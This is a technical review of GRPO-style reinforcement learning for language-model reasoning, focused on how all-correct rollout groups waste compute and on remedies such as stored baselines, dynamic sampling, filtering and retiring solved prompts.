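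The method also has to sample eight answers to every prompt before training to set the initial values. Without this step, training was unstable at first and ended at a lower accuracy. When Xu and Ding removed the stored values and kept only the batch-wide normalisation, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell substantially. This suggests that a batch-wide mean is a poor substitute for stored values when each prompt has only one rollout.

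The main experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each step used 2,048 rollouts. The single-stream method took one from each of 2,048 prompts, and GRPO took eight from each of 256 prompts. Across five competition benchmarks, the majority vote among 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with the single-stream method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer was nearly the same, at 56.0% with the single-stream method and 55.7% with GRPO. The single-stream method also samples uncertain prompts more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stored baseline.

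Xu and Ding found that 60% of GRPO's rollouts had zero advantage early in the run and over 80% did later. Their own method also produced a growing share of advantages within 0.02 of zero, which they interpret as a sign of accurate prediction rather than lost signal. That seems right, but it applies equally to GRPO on a solved prompt, because a group mean of 1 is also an accurate prediction when p is close to 1.

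Removing groups also saves time, because no rollout has to wait for the slowest member of its group. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven running times, Xu and Ding collected 24 rollouts in 112 seconds instead of 486 by starting 48 and keeping the first 24 to finish. In real training, this would favor short rollouts. Stored values are also useful where no group exists. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) uses them in a part of its training that includes only one selected segment per problem.

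### BV-Blend: history weighted by its uncertainty

Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, combine the group's own statistics with a history shared by similar prompts. A text encoder sorts the prompts into clusters, and the program keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline is

b = w × (cluster mean) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

and the program blends the variances with the same weight w. The weight is close to 1 when the cluster's history has a small standard error, meaning low variance or many observations, and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A cluster with no history has w = 0, which is ordinary GRPO.

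When every rollout in a group is correct, the group's variance is zero and each rollout's advantage is √w × (1 − m)/s, where m and s are the cluster's mean and standard deviation. With w = 0.8 and a cluster mean of 0.9, the advantage is +0.30. With a cluster mean of 0.6, it is +0.73, even if the policy's success rate on this prompt is 0.9. The baseline can be wrong because the prompt is easier or harder than its neighbors, or because the history is out of date.

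Chang and colleagues don't claim that the method is unbiased. Both the baseline and the scale include the rollout's own reward through the group's statistics. The history is also short. At their reported update rate of 0.9, nine tenths of the stored mean comes from the most recent batch that contained the cluster. This limits staleness but makes the estimate noisy when a batch has only 16 prompts.

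In the BV-Blend paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.7% over six mathematics scores with BV-Blend, compared with 45.5% with GRPO. The gain depended on how history and group statistics were weighted, since a fixed half-and-half blend scored 43.7%, below GRPO. The paper attributes the gain to a much higher share of prompts with a nonzero scaling factor, but that share doesn't distinguish useful updates from noisy ones. The improvement was clearest on the hardest prompts, so solved prompts probably weren't the main source of the gain.

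### A fixed baseline of one half

The simplest proposal is to give every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1 (Nie, Wu et al., *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, May 2026). This is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. A constant baseline causes no bias and can't go stale.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for 200 steps with groups of four answers. Test accuracy rose from 25.5% to an average of 73.8% over seven runs, compared with 28.4% when the group mean was the baseline. They call the comparison method DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller: 85.8%, against 81.7% with the group mean.

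Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. They argue that the group mean loses most of the available gradient when most groups are unanimous. The unbiasedness argument counts against this, at least for the average update. They calculate that at p = 0.25 the expected update is 1.43∇p with the group mean and 2∇p with the fixed baseline. A third method reached 45.9% with an expected update of only 1.02∇p, so the size of the expected update doesn't explain the ranking either.

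Small batches may be part of the explanation. According to its training log, one of the group-mean runs used 800 groups over 200 steps, or four per step, and 69% of the groups were unanimous. If the groups were independent, about 23% of the steps had only unanimous groups and therefore no reward-driven update. A typical large run, with hundreds of groups per step, would almost never have such a step.

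The starting accuracy of 25.5% was measured by taking the model's most likely token at each step. When Nie and colleagues instead sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 of the questions, the untrained model got 81.4% right. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from learning to finish or format an answer, especially as training cut off every rollout at 256 tokens. In the sampled test, the fixed baseline reached 93.2% and the group mean 85.3%, a difference of 8 points instead of 45. On the harder MATH-500 problems, with groups of eight, the fixed baseline averaged 29.3%, below the group mean's 32.3%, and its three runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%.

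The experiment is mostly about prompts that the model fails, since 55% of groups in the logged run were all-wrong and only 14.5% were all-correct. A baseline of one half is a poor choice for solved prompts. At p = 0.99, it gives the same expected gradient as the leave-one-out mean, but its average squared advantage before doubling is 0.25, about 22 times as large.

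## Measuring what solved prompts cost a run

The compute a run loses to solved prompts depends on how often it produces all-correct groups and how long the answers in those groups are. Training logs often omit both. They include average accuracy and sometimes the share of groups whose rewards don't vary, which counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together.

### What to log

At every step, the training program should count the correct rollouts in each group and record how many groups were all correct, all wrong, and mixed. It should also total the tokens it generated for each kind of group.

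The program should count solved prompts using the verifier's correctness scores, not the total reward, because a small length penalty can make rewards differ even when every answer in a group is correct. It should also count them before filtering. If it discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, the final batch contains only mixed groups, and a log of that batch would show no waste.

Token counts matter because rollouts differ in length. Suppose 30% of groups are all-correct with 1,000 tokens per rollout, 30% are all-wrong with 4,000, and the rest are mixed with 2,000. The all-correct groups then use 13% of the tokens, and the all-wrong groups use 52%. Wrong answers are often long because the model keeps generating until it hits the length limit, so counting groups can overstate how much compute solved prompts use.

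If a fraction a of the groups is all-correct, a run needs 1/(1 − a) times as many groups to collect the same number of mixed ones as it would if all-correct groups never came up. This factor is 1.33 when a is 25% and 2.9 when a is 65%, and it doesn't depend on the share of all-wrong groups. Zhang and colleagues apply the same formula to all-wrong groups and call the result the compute inflation factor. All-correct groups use slightly fewer GPU-hours if the program drops them before the policy update. Wei and colleagues estimated that generation took 80% of the GPU-hours for their terminal tasks. At that share, groups that use 25% of the tokens take about 20% of the GPU-hours if dropped and about 25% if kept.

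### Why one combined figure misleads

If a run starts with 50% of its groups all wrong and 10% all correct, and ends with those shares reversed, the combined figure is 60% at both points. It doesn't show that the model has improved a great deal, or that the remedy has changed from easier prompts to harder ones.

In the run that Nie and colleagues logged, only about a fifth of the unanimous groups were all-correct, so removing every all-correct group would still have left most of the unanimous ones.

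Aphale and Liu (2026) give a more extreme case in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then applied GRPO to each version. In one run of the version with the most imitation training, the success rate on test problems fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% by step 200. At a 2% success rate, 85% of a prompt's groups of eight answers are all wrong, and at 98% the same share are all correct. A figure that combines all-wrong and all-correct groups therefore can't distinguish a model that has collapsed from one that has nearly finished learning its training set.

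### How often a group comes out all-correct

The policy samples the rollouts in a group independently. If each one is correct with probability p, the probability that all G are correct is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The probability that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. For all-correct groups this gives:

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
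| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight are unanimous when p is below 0.083. By symmetry, the same is true above 0.917. For groups of 16, the upper threshold is about 0.958.

Larger groups are less often all-correct, but each all-correct group wastes more rollouts. At a per-rollout success rate of p = 0.99, going from 8 to 16 rollouts lowers the share of groups that are all-correct from 92% to 85%, but raises the average number of rollouts in all-correct groups from 7.4 to 13.6 each time the prompt comes up.

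The average accuracy of a batch isn't enough to predict its all-correct share. In a batch of 120 prompts where 40 have p = 0.5, 40 have p = 0.9 and 40 have p = 0.99, the average success rate is about 0.80. If every prompt had that rate, 16% of groups of eight would be all-correct. With the actual mix, the expected number is 0.2 + 17.2 + 36.9, or about 54 groups, which is 45% of the batch. The share depends mostly on how many prompts are close to p = 1, so it can keep rising while average accuracy barely changes.

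Bay and Yearick checked this arithmetic in their simulated run with 6,000 prompts. They compared the measured share of unanimous groups with the average of p^G + (1 − p)^G over the prompts' current success rates, and the formula accounted for 99.9% of the variation. The share rose toward 100% as the simulated policy mastered its prompts. The simulated rollouts are independent by design, so the close fit confirms the calculation but doesn't show how any particular language model behaves.

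### An all-correct group does not prove that p = 1

Eight correct answers out of eight are fairly weak evidence that a policy has mastered a prompt. A policy with a success rate of only 69% would still get all eight right about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 69%. Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen raise the bound to 83%, and raising it above 99% takes about 300 in a row.

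Zhang and colleagues estimate the success rate p by assuming at first that all success rates are equally likely. After c correct answers in n attempts, their estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). For eight correct answers in eight attempts, the estimate is 0.9, which means the policy would still fail one time in ten.

A better estimate uses the other prompts in the dataset. In the batch of 120 prompts above, about a third of the all-correct groups come from prompts with p = 0.9 and nearly all the rest from prompts with p = 0.99. On the next visit, a prompt with p = 0.9 would produce a mixed group 57% of the time, and one with p = 0.99 only 8% of the time. One group isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so it helps to log results by prompt as well as by step. Two all-correct groups in a row can then be counted as 16 correct answers out of 16, provided that the policy hasn't changed much in between.

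The share of all-correct groups is an upper limit on the share of compute a perfect filter could save, because some of those groups come from prompts that are still worth training on, and it's impossible to tell before sampling which of their groups will be mixed.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MINER*, also argue that answering correctly 16 times out of 16 doesn't amount to mastery. Their method derives a reward from the model's uncertainty on all-correct groups. On a mathematics test, it gained nothing over GRPO at the easier levels and 5.2% at the harder ones. They interpret this as a sign that the method strengthens fragile solutions. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison sorts test problems by difficulty and doesn't measure how often the policy fails on the training prompts. The sampling argument is simpler and doesn't depend on their method.

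### Shares measured in real runs

Most published figures count all-correct and all-wrong groups together. *EP-GRPO* has the most detailed log, from a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. Rewards didn't vary in 9,922 of the 16,882 recorded training steps (58.8%). The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

Those 9,922 steps used over 46 million tokens, or about 4,600 per step and 580 for each of eight rollouts, so each step probably contained just one group. If so, nearly three in five steps had no reward-driven update, which is far worse than losing three in five groups from a large batch. *EP-GRPO* treats the rising share as a failure that the model doesn't outgrow, but it could just as well be a sign of progress, with solved problems replacing failed ones.

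Jiang and colleagues count all-correct groups separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. About 25% of the rollouts were in all-correct groups. A prompt that the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 produces an all-correct group of 16 only 19% of the time, so the share would probably have been higher with groups of eight.

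Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, where the all-correct share was much larger: they report over 65% of prompts in one place and 60% in another. The training questions seem to have been easy for this model. Even after training, it averaged only about 64% on held-out questions from MedMCQA, the exam collection that supplied most of the training data. The description of the data filter is ambiguous, but they may have kept the questions the starting model already answered correctly, which would account for much of the difference.

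The share of all-correct prompts depends more on how hard the problems are for the model than on their subject. Jiang and colleagues report a much lower share when they trained a Llama-based model on mathematics, because it was weaker at the problems than the Qwen models. They expect the share to grow as base models improve. That seems right for a fixed set of problems, though developers can also switch to harder ones.

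*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots how often all-wrong and all-correct groups occur during a training run with Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. All-wrong groups dominate early, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. The paper then proposes having a second model rank the answers in these unanimous groups.

| Run | Group size | What the figure counts | Share |
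|---|---|---|---|
| *EP-GRPO*, MATH | 8 | Both kinds | 54% early, 62% late |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3 on mathematics | 16 | All-correct | About 25% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 on medicine | 16 | All-correct | 60% to over 65% |

These figures are too few, and the runs too different, to give a typical value, but they suggest that a team should measure its own share of all-correct groups before choosing a remedy. A method that eliminated these groups without extra computation would produce 1.33 times as many mixed groups from the same amount of generation in the mathematics run, and between 2.5 and 2.9 times as many in the medical run.

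### The Advantage Collapse Rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), published at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes the Advantage Collapse Rate as a warning sign. This is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶, so it counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together. Computing it takes no extra work, since GRPO needs the standard deviations anyway. In the paper's main GRPO runs, on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty with groups of eight, the average rate ranged from 45% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 28% for one with 14 billion.

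The paper also tests whether the rate early in a run predicts the final result. It covers 245 setups that combine five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. For each one, it compares the average rate over the first 100 steps with the final accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems. The correlation was −0.785, and the best-fitting line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

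with accuracy in percentage points and the rate as a fraction. A run with an early rate of 20% would be expected to reach about 45%, and one with a rate of 50% about 37%. The early rate accounts for 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

Much of that variation probably comes from the models themselves. Small models fail more problems, so they have more all-wrong groups, and they also end up less accurate whatever the training method. In the main runs, Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version had average collapse rates of 37% and 35%, but final MATH-500 scores of 36.8% and 68.9%. The two-point gap in collapse rate can't explain the 32-point gap in accuracy, and the models had started at 28.0% and 63.0%.

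Lowering the collapse rate doesn't always help either. Sampling at a higher temperature reduces it by making the rollouts more varied, but accuracy was best at moderate temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. The paper calls a low rate necessary but not sufficient.

The rate has a more basic limitation as a measure of solved prompts, because it counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together. The paper finds that both very easy and very hard problems raise the rate. The paper also notes that all-wrong groups dominate early training when rewards are rare, and the prediction uses only the first 100 steps. A high early rate is a good reason to look at the data, but only separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups can show whether the problems are too easy or too hard.

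Small batches also make the rate noisy. These runs used eight GPUs with one problem each, so the rate for a single step can only be a multiple of 12.5%. Averaging over 100 steps covers 800 groups and removes most of the noise.

### Whether solved prompts still teach

A group of all-correct answers contributes no reward-driven update. However, a prompt that looks solved on a chart may still produce some groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and it may also affect the model through the other terms in the training objective.

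*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on Zero-Variance MATH, a set of 190 MATH problems for which 512 rollouts sampled from the model were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

The selection almost guarantees this result. A problem solved 512 times out of 512 has a success rate of at least 99.4% with 95% confidence, so at least 95% of its groups of eight would be all-correct at the start of training. The test confirms that the KL penalty still affects training on such problems after the reward stops doing so. It doesn't give separate results for solved and failed problems, so it can't show what training on solved ones alone would do. It is also weak evidence about a prompt with a single all-correct group, whose success rate could easily be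 90%. In the same paper, training on problems that the starting model solved eight times out of eight still gave small, stable gains, and occasional mixed groups are a likely reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared a strong and a basic variant of GRPO at several checkpoints. For each, they recorded the share of problems with no correct rollout and the test score relative to the better of the two variants. The correlation was −0.86, so the variant with more all-wrong groups tended to score worse. This correlation concerns problems with no correct rollouts, so it isn't evidence about solved prompts. Part of it is almost inevitable, since a weaker model fails more problems in both training and testing. The checkpoints also come from the same runs, so they aren't independent observations.

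They didn't measure all-correct groups in this comparison. They extend the point to these groups through a theorem about the gradient, which is correct but doesn't cover test scores. If anything, the correlation for all-correct groups should have the opposite sign, because a better model solves more of its training prompts every time. A high share of all-correct groups means wasted compute, but it doesn't mean the model is performing badly.

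In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, for 1,024 rollouts per step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on a set of 1,209 problems.

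Training accuracy on the problem levelled off close to 100% before step 100. The average over six mathematics benchmarks then rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem instead, training accuracy also levelled off before step 100, and the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this later improvement post-saturation generalisation.

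The result is consistent with the zero update, because a step with 128 groups can still include mixed ones when accuracy is close to 100%. About ten groups per step would be mixed at p = 0.99, and about one at p = 0.999. The single wrong rollout in such a group gets a large negative advantage, so rare failures could keep supplying a reward signal for hundreds of steps after the accuracy curve looks flat.

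Direct evidence supports another explanation, the entropy bonus. The default setup included a small bonus, which acts on all-correct groups too. Without it, the model improved little after step 150, around the time training accuracy levelled off. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added 0.8 more. The policy also kept changing on the training problem after the model had solved it. By step 1,860, the model's answers to that problem mixed a correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, although its answers to test problems remained normal.

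In some of the controls, this model improved with little or no reward. Training with the entropy bonus alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4%. Replacing the correct answer with 929725 gave 64.4%, although the model would almost never produce that number and so nearly every group must have been all-wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in their experiments to the model learning to format its answers, and the untrained model sometimes failed to give a final answer.

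The reward still accounted for most of the total gain. Training with only the reward-driven part of the loss raised accuracy to 71.8%, so one-example training works without the entropy bonus. But that figure covers the whole run, and most of the gain came before or around the time the model solved the problem.

Measurement error could also account for some of the smaller late gain of 3.4 points. A control with every part of the loss switched off scored 39.8% on MATH-500, compared with 36.0% for the untrained model, even though the model should not have changed. In that comparison, Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each benchmark, which favors lucky scores. An average over six benchmarks is less noisy than one score, though, and the 9.9-point gain is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

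You can't tell from a flat accuracy curve whether one group per step is mixed or none is. Logging the mixed groups after step 100 would show how much reward signal remained, and repeating the run with the entropy bonus switched off from step 100 would show how much of the later gain depended on the bonus.

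## Discarding solved prompts after their answers are sampled

The simplest remedy is to sample as usual, discard every unanimous group, and update the policy on the mixed ones. This doesn't recover the compute used for the discarded rollouts, but it can keep the batch from running short of useful groups as the policy improves, if the program draws more prompts to replace the discarded ones.

### Dynamic sampling

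*DAPO* calls this method dynamic sampling. One training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates G rollouts for each.
2. The verifier marks the rollouts, and the program discards every group that is all correct or all wrong.
3. The mixed groups go into a buffer. If the buffer holds too few, the program draws more prompts and repeats the first two steps with the same policy.
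4. Once the buffer is full, the program computes the advantages and updates the policy.

The policy doesn't change between draws, so every rollout in the batch comes from the current policy. The original run used batches of 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

In the published ablation, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO. Four other changes, to the clipping, the treatment of overlong answers and the averaging of the loss, raised this to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%, the largest gain in the table. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so eight points is between two and three questions, and the table gives only one score per setting. The table also doesn't show what dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO.

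The original procedure sets no limit on redraws, so it could run forever on a dataset that the policy has completely solved. Training libraries therefore add a cap. With the example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, the program draws 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512, and stops with an error if the batch isn't full after ten draws. This would happen if fewer than about one group in 30 were mixed. The *DAPO* guide for another library, ms-swift, suggests at most three redraws.

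NVIDIA's software also logs the number of draws and the number of mixed rollouts it discarded because the batch was full. Its filter keeps any group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero, so if training also uses a length penalty, the filter should test the correctness scores and not the total reward.

### What it costs to fill a batch

If a share u of groups is unanimous, filling a batch with mixed groups requires sampling, on average, 1/(1 − u) times as many groups as the batch holds. When u is 60%, this factor is 2.5, so a batch of 512 mixed groups requires sampling 1,280 groups. With 16 rollouts per group, the policy generates 20,480 rollouts to train on 8,192. If prompts are drawn in whole batches, the factor rises to 3, because each draw of 512 prompts yields about 205 mixed groups and it takes three draws to get 512.

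These shares are realistic. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that, over the first 200 steps of training with groups of eight, about 34% of groups were mixed for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 44–49% for larger ones. These percentages correspond to factors of 2.9 and 2.0–2.3. Over three fifths of the smallest model's groups were all wrong, so solved prompts accounted for few of its discards. All-correct groups made up a larger share of the discards as the models got larger.

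Refilling collects the mixed groups into fewer, larger updates, but it doesn't get more signal out of each rollout. If 60% of groups are unanimous, 1,000 groups contain 400 mixed ones whether or not the program refills its batches. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) left refilling out of their training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* because they considered its effect similar to that of a larger batch.

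A claim that dynamic sampling is faster can therefore refer to update steps, rollouts or clock time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing methods by the total resources they use to reach a given quality, because a method can change both the number of steps and the resources each step uses. *DAPO* reports reaching the same accuracy in fewer steps, but if each step needs three times as many rollouts, a run must take less than a third as many steps to save any rollouts.

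Wall-clock time usually grows more slowly than the number of rollouts, because extra rollouts can run on the many GPUs that would otherwise sit idle while the longest rollout finishes. In *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), DAPO generated eight rollouts for each of 1,536 prompts per step, and GRPO did so for 512. Generation took about 500 seconds with DAPO and 250 with GRPO, or twice as long for three times as many rollouts.

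Drawing in successive rounds is slower, because each round lasts until its longest rollout finishes. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, measured this over five steps in which about 41% of the samples were usable. Training without dynamic sampling ran 2.45 times as fast as training with a simple version of it. Xiaomi then changed the software to start new rollouts as soon as GPUs became free, which made dynamic sampling 2.29 times as fast as before. That nearly closes the gap, but the run without dynamic sampling used the old software, and the new software would probably have sped it up too.

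Another way to avoid repeated rounds is to adjust how many prompts are drawn. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) draws prompts once per step and bases the number on how many usable rollouts the last draw produced. If 1,000 prompts gave 400 usable groups and the target is 512, the next draw would need 1,280 prompts at the same rate. The method raises the number only part of the way, for example to 1,140, so that a single step doesn't change it too much. The batch size then varies around the target, and no usable groups are discarded.

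### Whether refilling improves accuracy

Later comparisons show much smaller gains than the original ablation, and some show losses. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) added filtering and refilling to GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found slightly lower average accuracy. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that DAPO scored below GRPO on two Qwen3 models, although it compared the complete methods, which also differ in clipping and loss averaging.

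| Comparison | Test | Without refilling | With refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 42% | 50% |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Four benchmarks | 42.2% | 42.9% |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Four benchmarks | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| *Cost-Aware Learning*, 1.5B model | Four benchmarks | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Jiang, Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Five benchmarks | 41.8% | 40.6% |
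| Jiang, Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five benchmarks | 50.3% | 49.4% |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of dynamic sampling, because both methods used the same token-level loss and shared settings. In these rows, dynamic sampling gained about one point while using three times as many rollouts per step. With equal rollouts, plain GRPO might well have come out ahead.

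*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also finds no accuracy gain. It suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only the inferior ones. This explanation is doubtful because DAPO keeps or discards all the answers to a prompt together, so this can't happen unless the software differed from the published method.

### Dropping groups without replacing them

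A cheaper option is to drop the unanimous groups and train on whatever is left. Khatri and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with 48 mathematics problems per step and 16 rollouts for each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which accuracy has made half its gain from R₀ to A. B measures how steeply accuracy rises.

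In their first comparison, which used up to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, dropping the groups gave a higher ceiling. They later took their complete recipe, put the unanimous groups back into the loss, and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the original, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs, so the longer test doesn't confirm the higher ceiling. Dropping the groups is still a sensible default because it saves the compute of training on those groups and needs no extra rollouts.

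Developers who use a KL penalty or an entropy bonus must also decide whether to drop the groups from those terms. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tried dropping them with a 7-billion-parameter model. On hard problems, this reduced the instability but didn't stop entropy from growing out of control. Removing both terms worked best on those problems, so the final recipe uses the terms only on easy problems.

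In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang and colleagues found that dropping zero-advantage rollouts from groups of 16 was less efficient and less accurate than their own method, which varies the number of rollouts per prompt. Any filter that acts after generation has this limitation.

### Keeping only evenly split groups

VCRL uses a stricter filter. It scores each group by dividing its reward variance by the maximum possible variance. The score is 4k(G − k)/G² when k of G rollouts are correct and G is even. VCRL keeps groups that score at least 0.3 for the first 20 steps and at least 0.8 after that. With 16 rollouts, the later threshold keeps groups with 5 to 11 correct answers.

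This discards many useful groups. A group with 12 correct answers out of 16 fails the threshold, even though its GRPO multiplier σ is 0.43, compared with a maximum of 0.50. At a success rate of 0.9, a prompt's group is mixed 81% of the time but passes the threshold less than 2% of the time.

To fill the gaps, VCRL keeps a memory bank of prompts whose groups passed the threshold earlier, and it can reuse each prompt up to twice. The bank stores the prompts without their answers, and VCRL samples new answers from the current policy, which requires new rollouts.

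On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy rose from 41.8% with GRPO to 44.7% with the filter and 49.4% with both the filter and the memory bank. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50.3% to 52.7% and 57.8%. The main comparison ran for 500 steps, and refilling from the bank can double the rollouts in a step, so some of the gain may come from extra compute. DAPO also trains on full batches of mixed groups but scored only 40.6% on Qwen3-4B, so full batches alone don't explain the result. A comparison with equal numbers of rollouts would show how much the choice of prompts matters.

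### Retiring solved prompts

To save rollouts, the program has to stop drawing solved prompts. Khatri and colleagues track each prompt's success rate and permanently remove the prompt once the rate reaches 0.9. They call this No-Positive-Resampling, and it relies on the observation that prompts usually stay easy once they become easy.

They report that retirement raised the ceiling on held-out problems as well as improving efficiency. The evidence for the higher ceiling is fairly weak, because it comes from the shorter comparisons, and the seven choices they list for the longer tests don't include retirement. Their summary also lists data curricula among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. The efficiency gain is easier to believe, because if 40% of groups are all-correct, removing those prompts yields 1.67 times as many mixed groups from the same number of rollouts.

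A threshold of 0.9 can retire prompts by luck. If the rule uses only the latest 16 rollouts, it removes any prompt with at least 15 correct. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 14% chance of being removed on each visit and a 45% chance of being removed within four visits. Pooling results from several visits makes these mistakes rarer, but the older results delay the retirement of prompts that the policy has only recently learned.

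### What published recipes do

*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes several rounds of filtering. Before training, Mistral's team had a model answer each problem 16 times and removed the problems it never solved or solved too often. They trained a stronger model on the remaining problems and used it to grade the whole collection again, since the first model would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable. They also removed problems with suspect reference answers. Together, these steps cut the mathematics problems from 501,000 to 38,000. During training, the team filtered out groups with zero advantage. Between stages, they made the data harder by removing completely solved problems or restoring difficult ones they had filtered out.

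Mistral's team also tried to discard fewer groups by rewarding code for the fraction of tests it passed. The run discarded a third as much data, but scored 2% lower on a coding benchmark after 250 steps. The extra groups may carry a misleading signal, so discarding less data isn't necessarily an improvement.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes "active sampling", a more efficient form of dynamic sampling that removes groups with no reward signal and keeps the batch size constant. The team extended training of the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps with further passes over the same prompts. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and performance hadn't fully levelled off. The result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it shows that a dataset can remain useful over repeated passes.

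Before training, Xiaomi's team removed mathematics problems with a success rate above 90%, and during training they used dynamic sampling. As the policy solved more problems, filling a batch took more rollouts. *MiMo* reports that completely removing solved problems made policy updates unstable in preliminary tests, but gives no figures. The team instead moved these problems to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%. They report that this kept training stable and made sampling more efficient.

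*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an attempt to train a much larger model without discarding groups. Sampling more rollouts per prompt lowered the rate of unanimous groups by 17%, but about 5% of groups were still unanimous after all the changes to the recipe. Larger groups also use more compute on every prompt, including the solved ones.

### How filtering changes the weight of each prompt

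*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. The filter does change the mix of prompts in the batch. If a third of the prompts have a success rate of 0.5, a third 0.9 and a third 0.99, then with groups of eight, the refilled batch would be about 61% prompts with a success rate of 0.5, 35% with 0.9 and 5% with 0.99.

Every answer in the discarded groups has zero advantage, so removing them changes only the scale of GRPO's expected update. The three kinds of prompt contribute in the same proportions with or without the filter, so any bias toward medium difficulty comes from GRPO itself.

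Stricter filters change the proportions. With VCRL's later threshold and groups of 16, prompts with a success rate of 0.5 would make up 98% of the groups that pass and those with a rate of 0.9 only 2%, whereas a retired prompt gets no weight.

Refilling can also favor short answers if the program stops as soon as it has enough groups. *MiMo* avoids most of this problem by selecting groups in the order they started. It stops the remaining rollouts only when everything that started before the selected groups has finished.

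### Stale answers and forgotten prompts

Storing mixed groups with their answers would save the rollouts VCRL spends on refilling. But the stored answers come from an older policy and become less representative as training continues. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested reuse on prompts the policy currently fails, by adding an old correct answer to the group. When they used the old policy's probabilities in the probability ratio, average accuracy was 41.8%, slightly below plain GRPO's 42.2%. Recomputing the probabilities under the current policy raised it to 42.8%. Using the old answer only to calculate the advantages of the new ones gave 43.1%. The differences are small, but they fit the concern about stale answers.

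A simple safeguard is to discard stored answers after a fixed number of steps. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* uses an age limit because, with a storage limit alone, larger models would replace old answers sooner, since they produce more mixed groups and would fill the storage faster.

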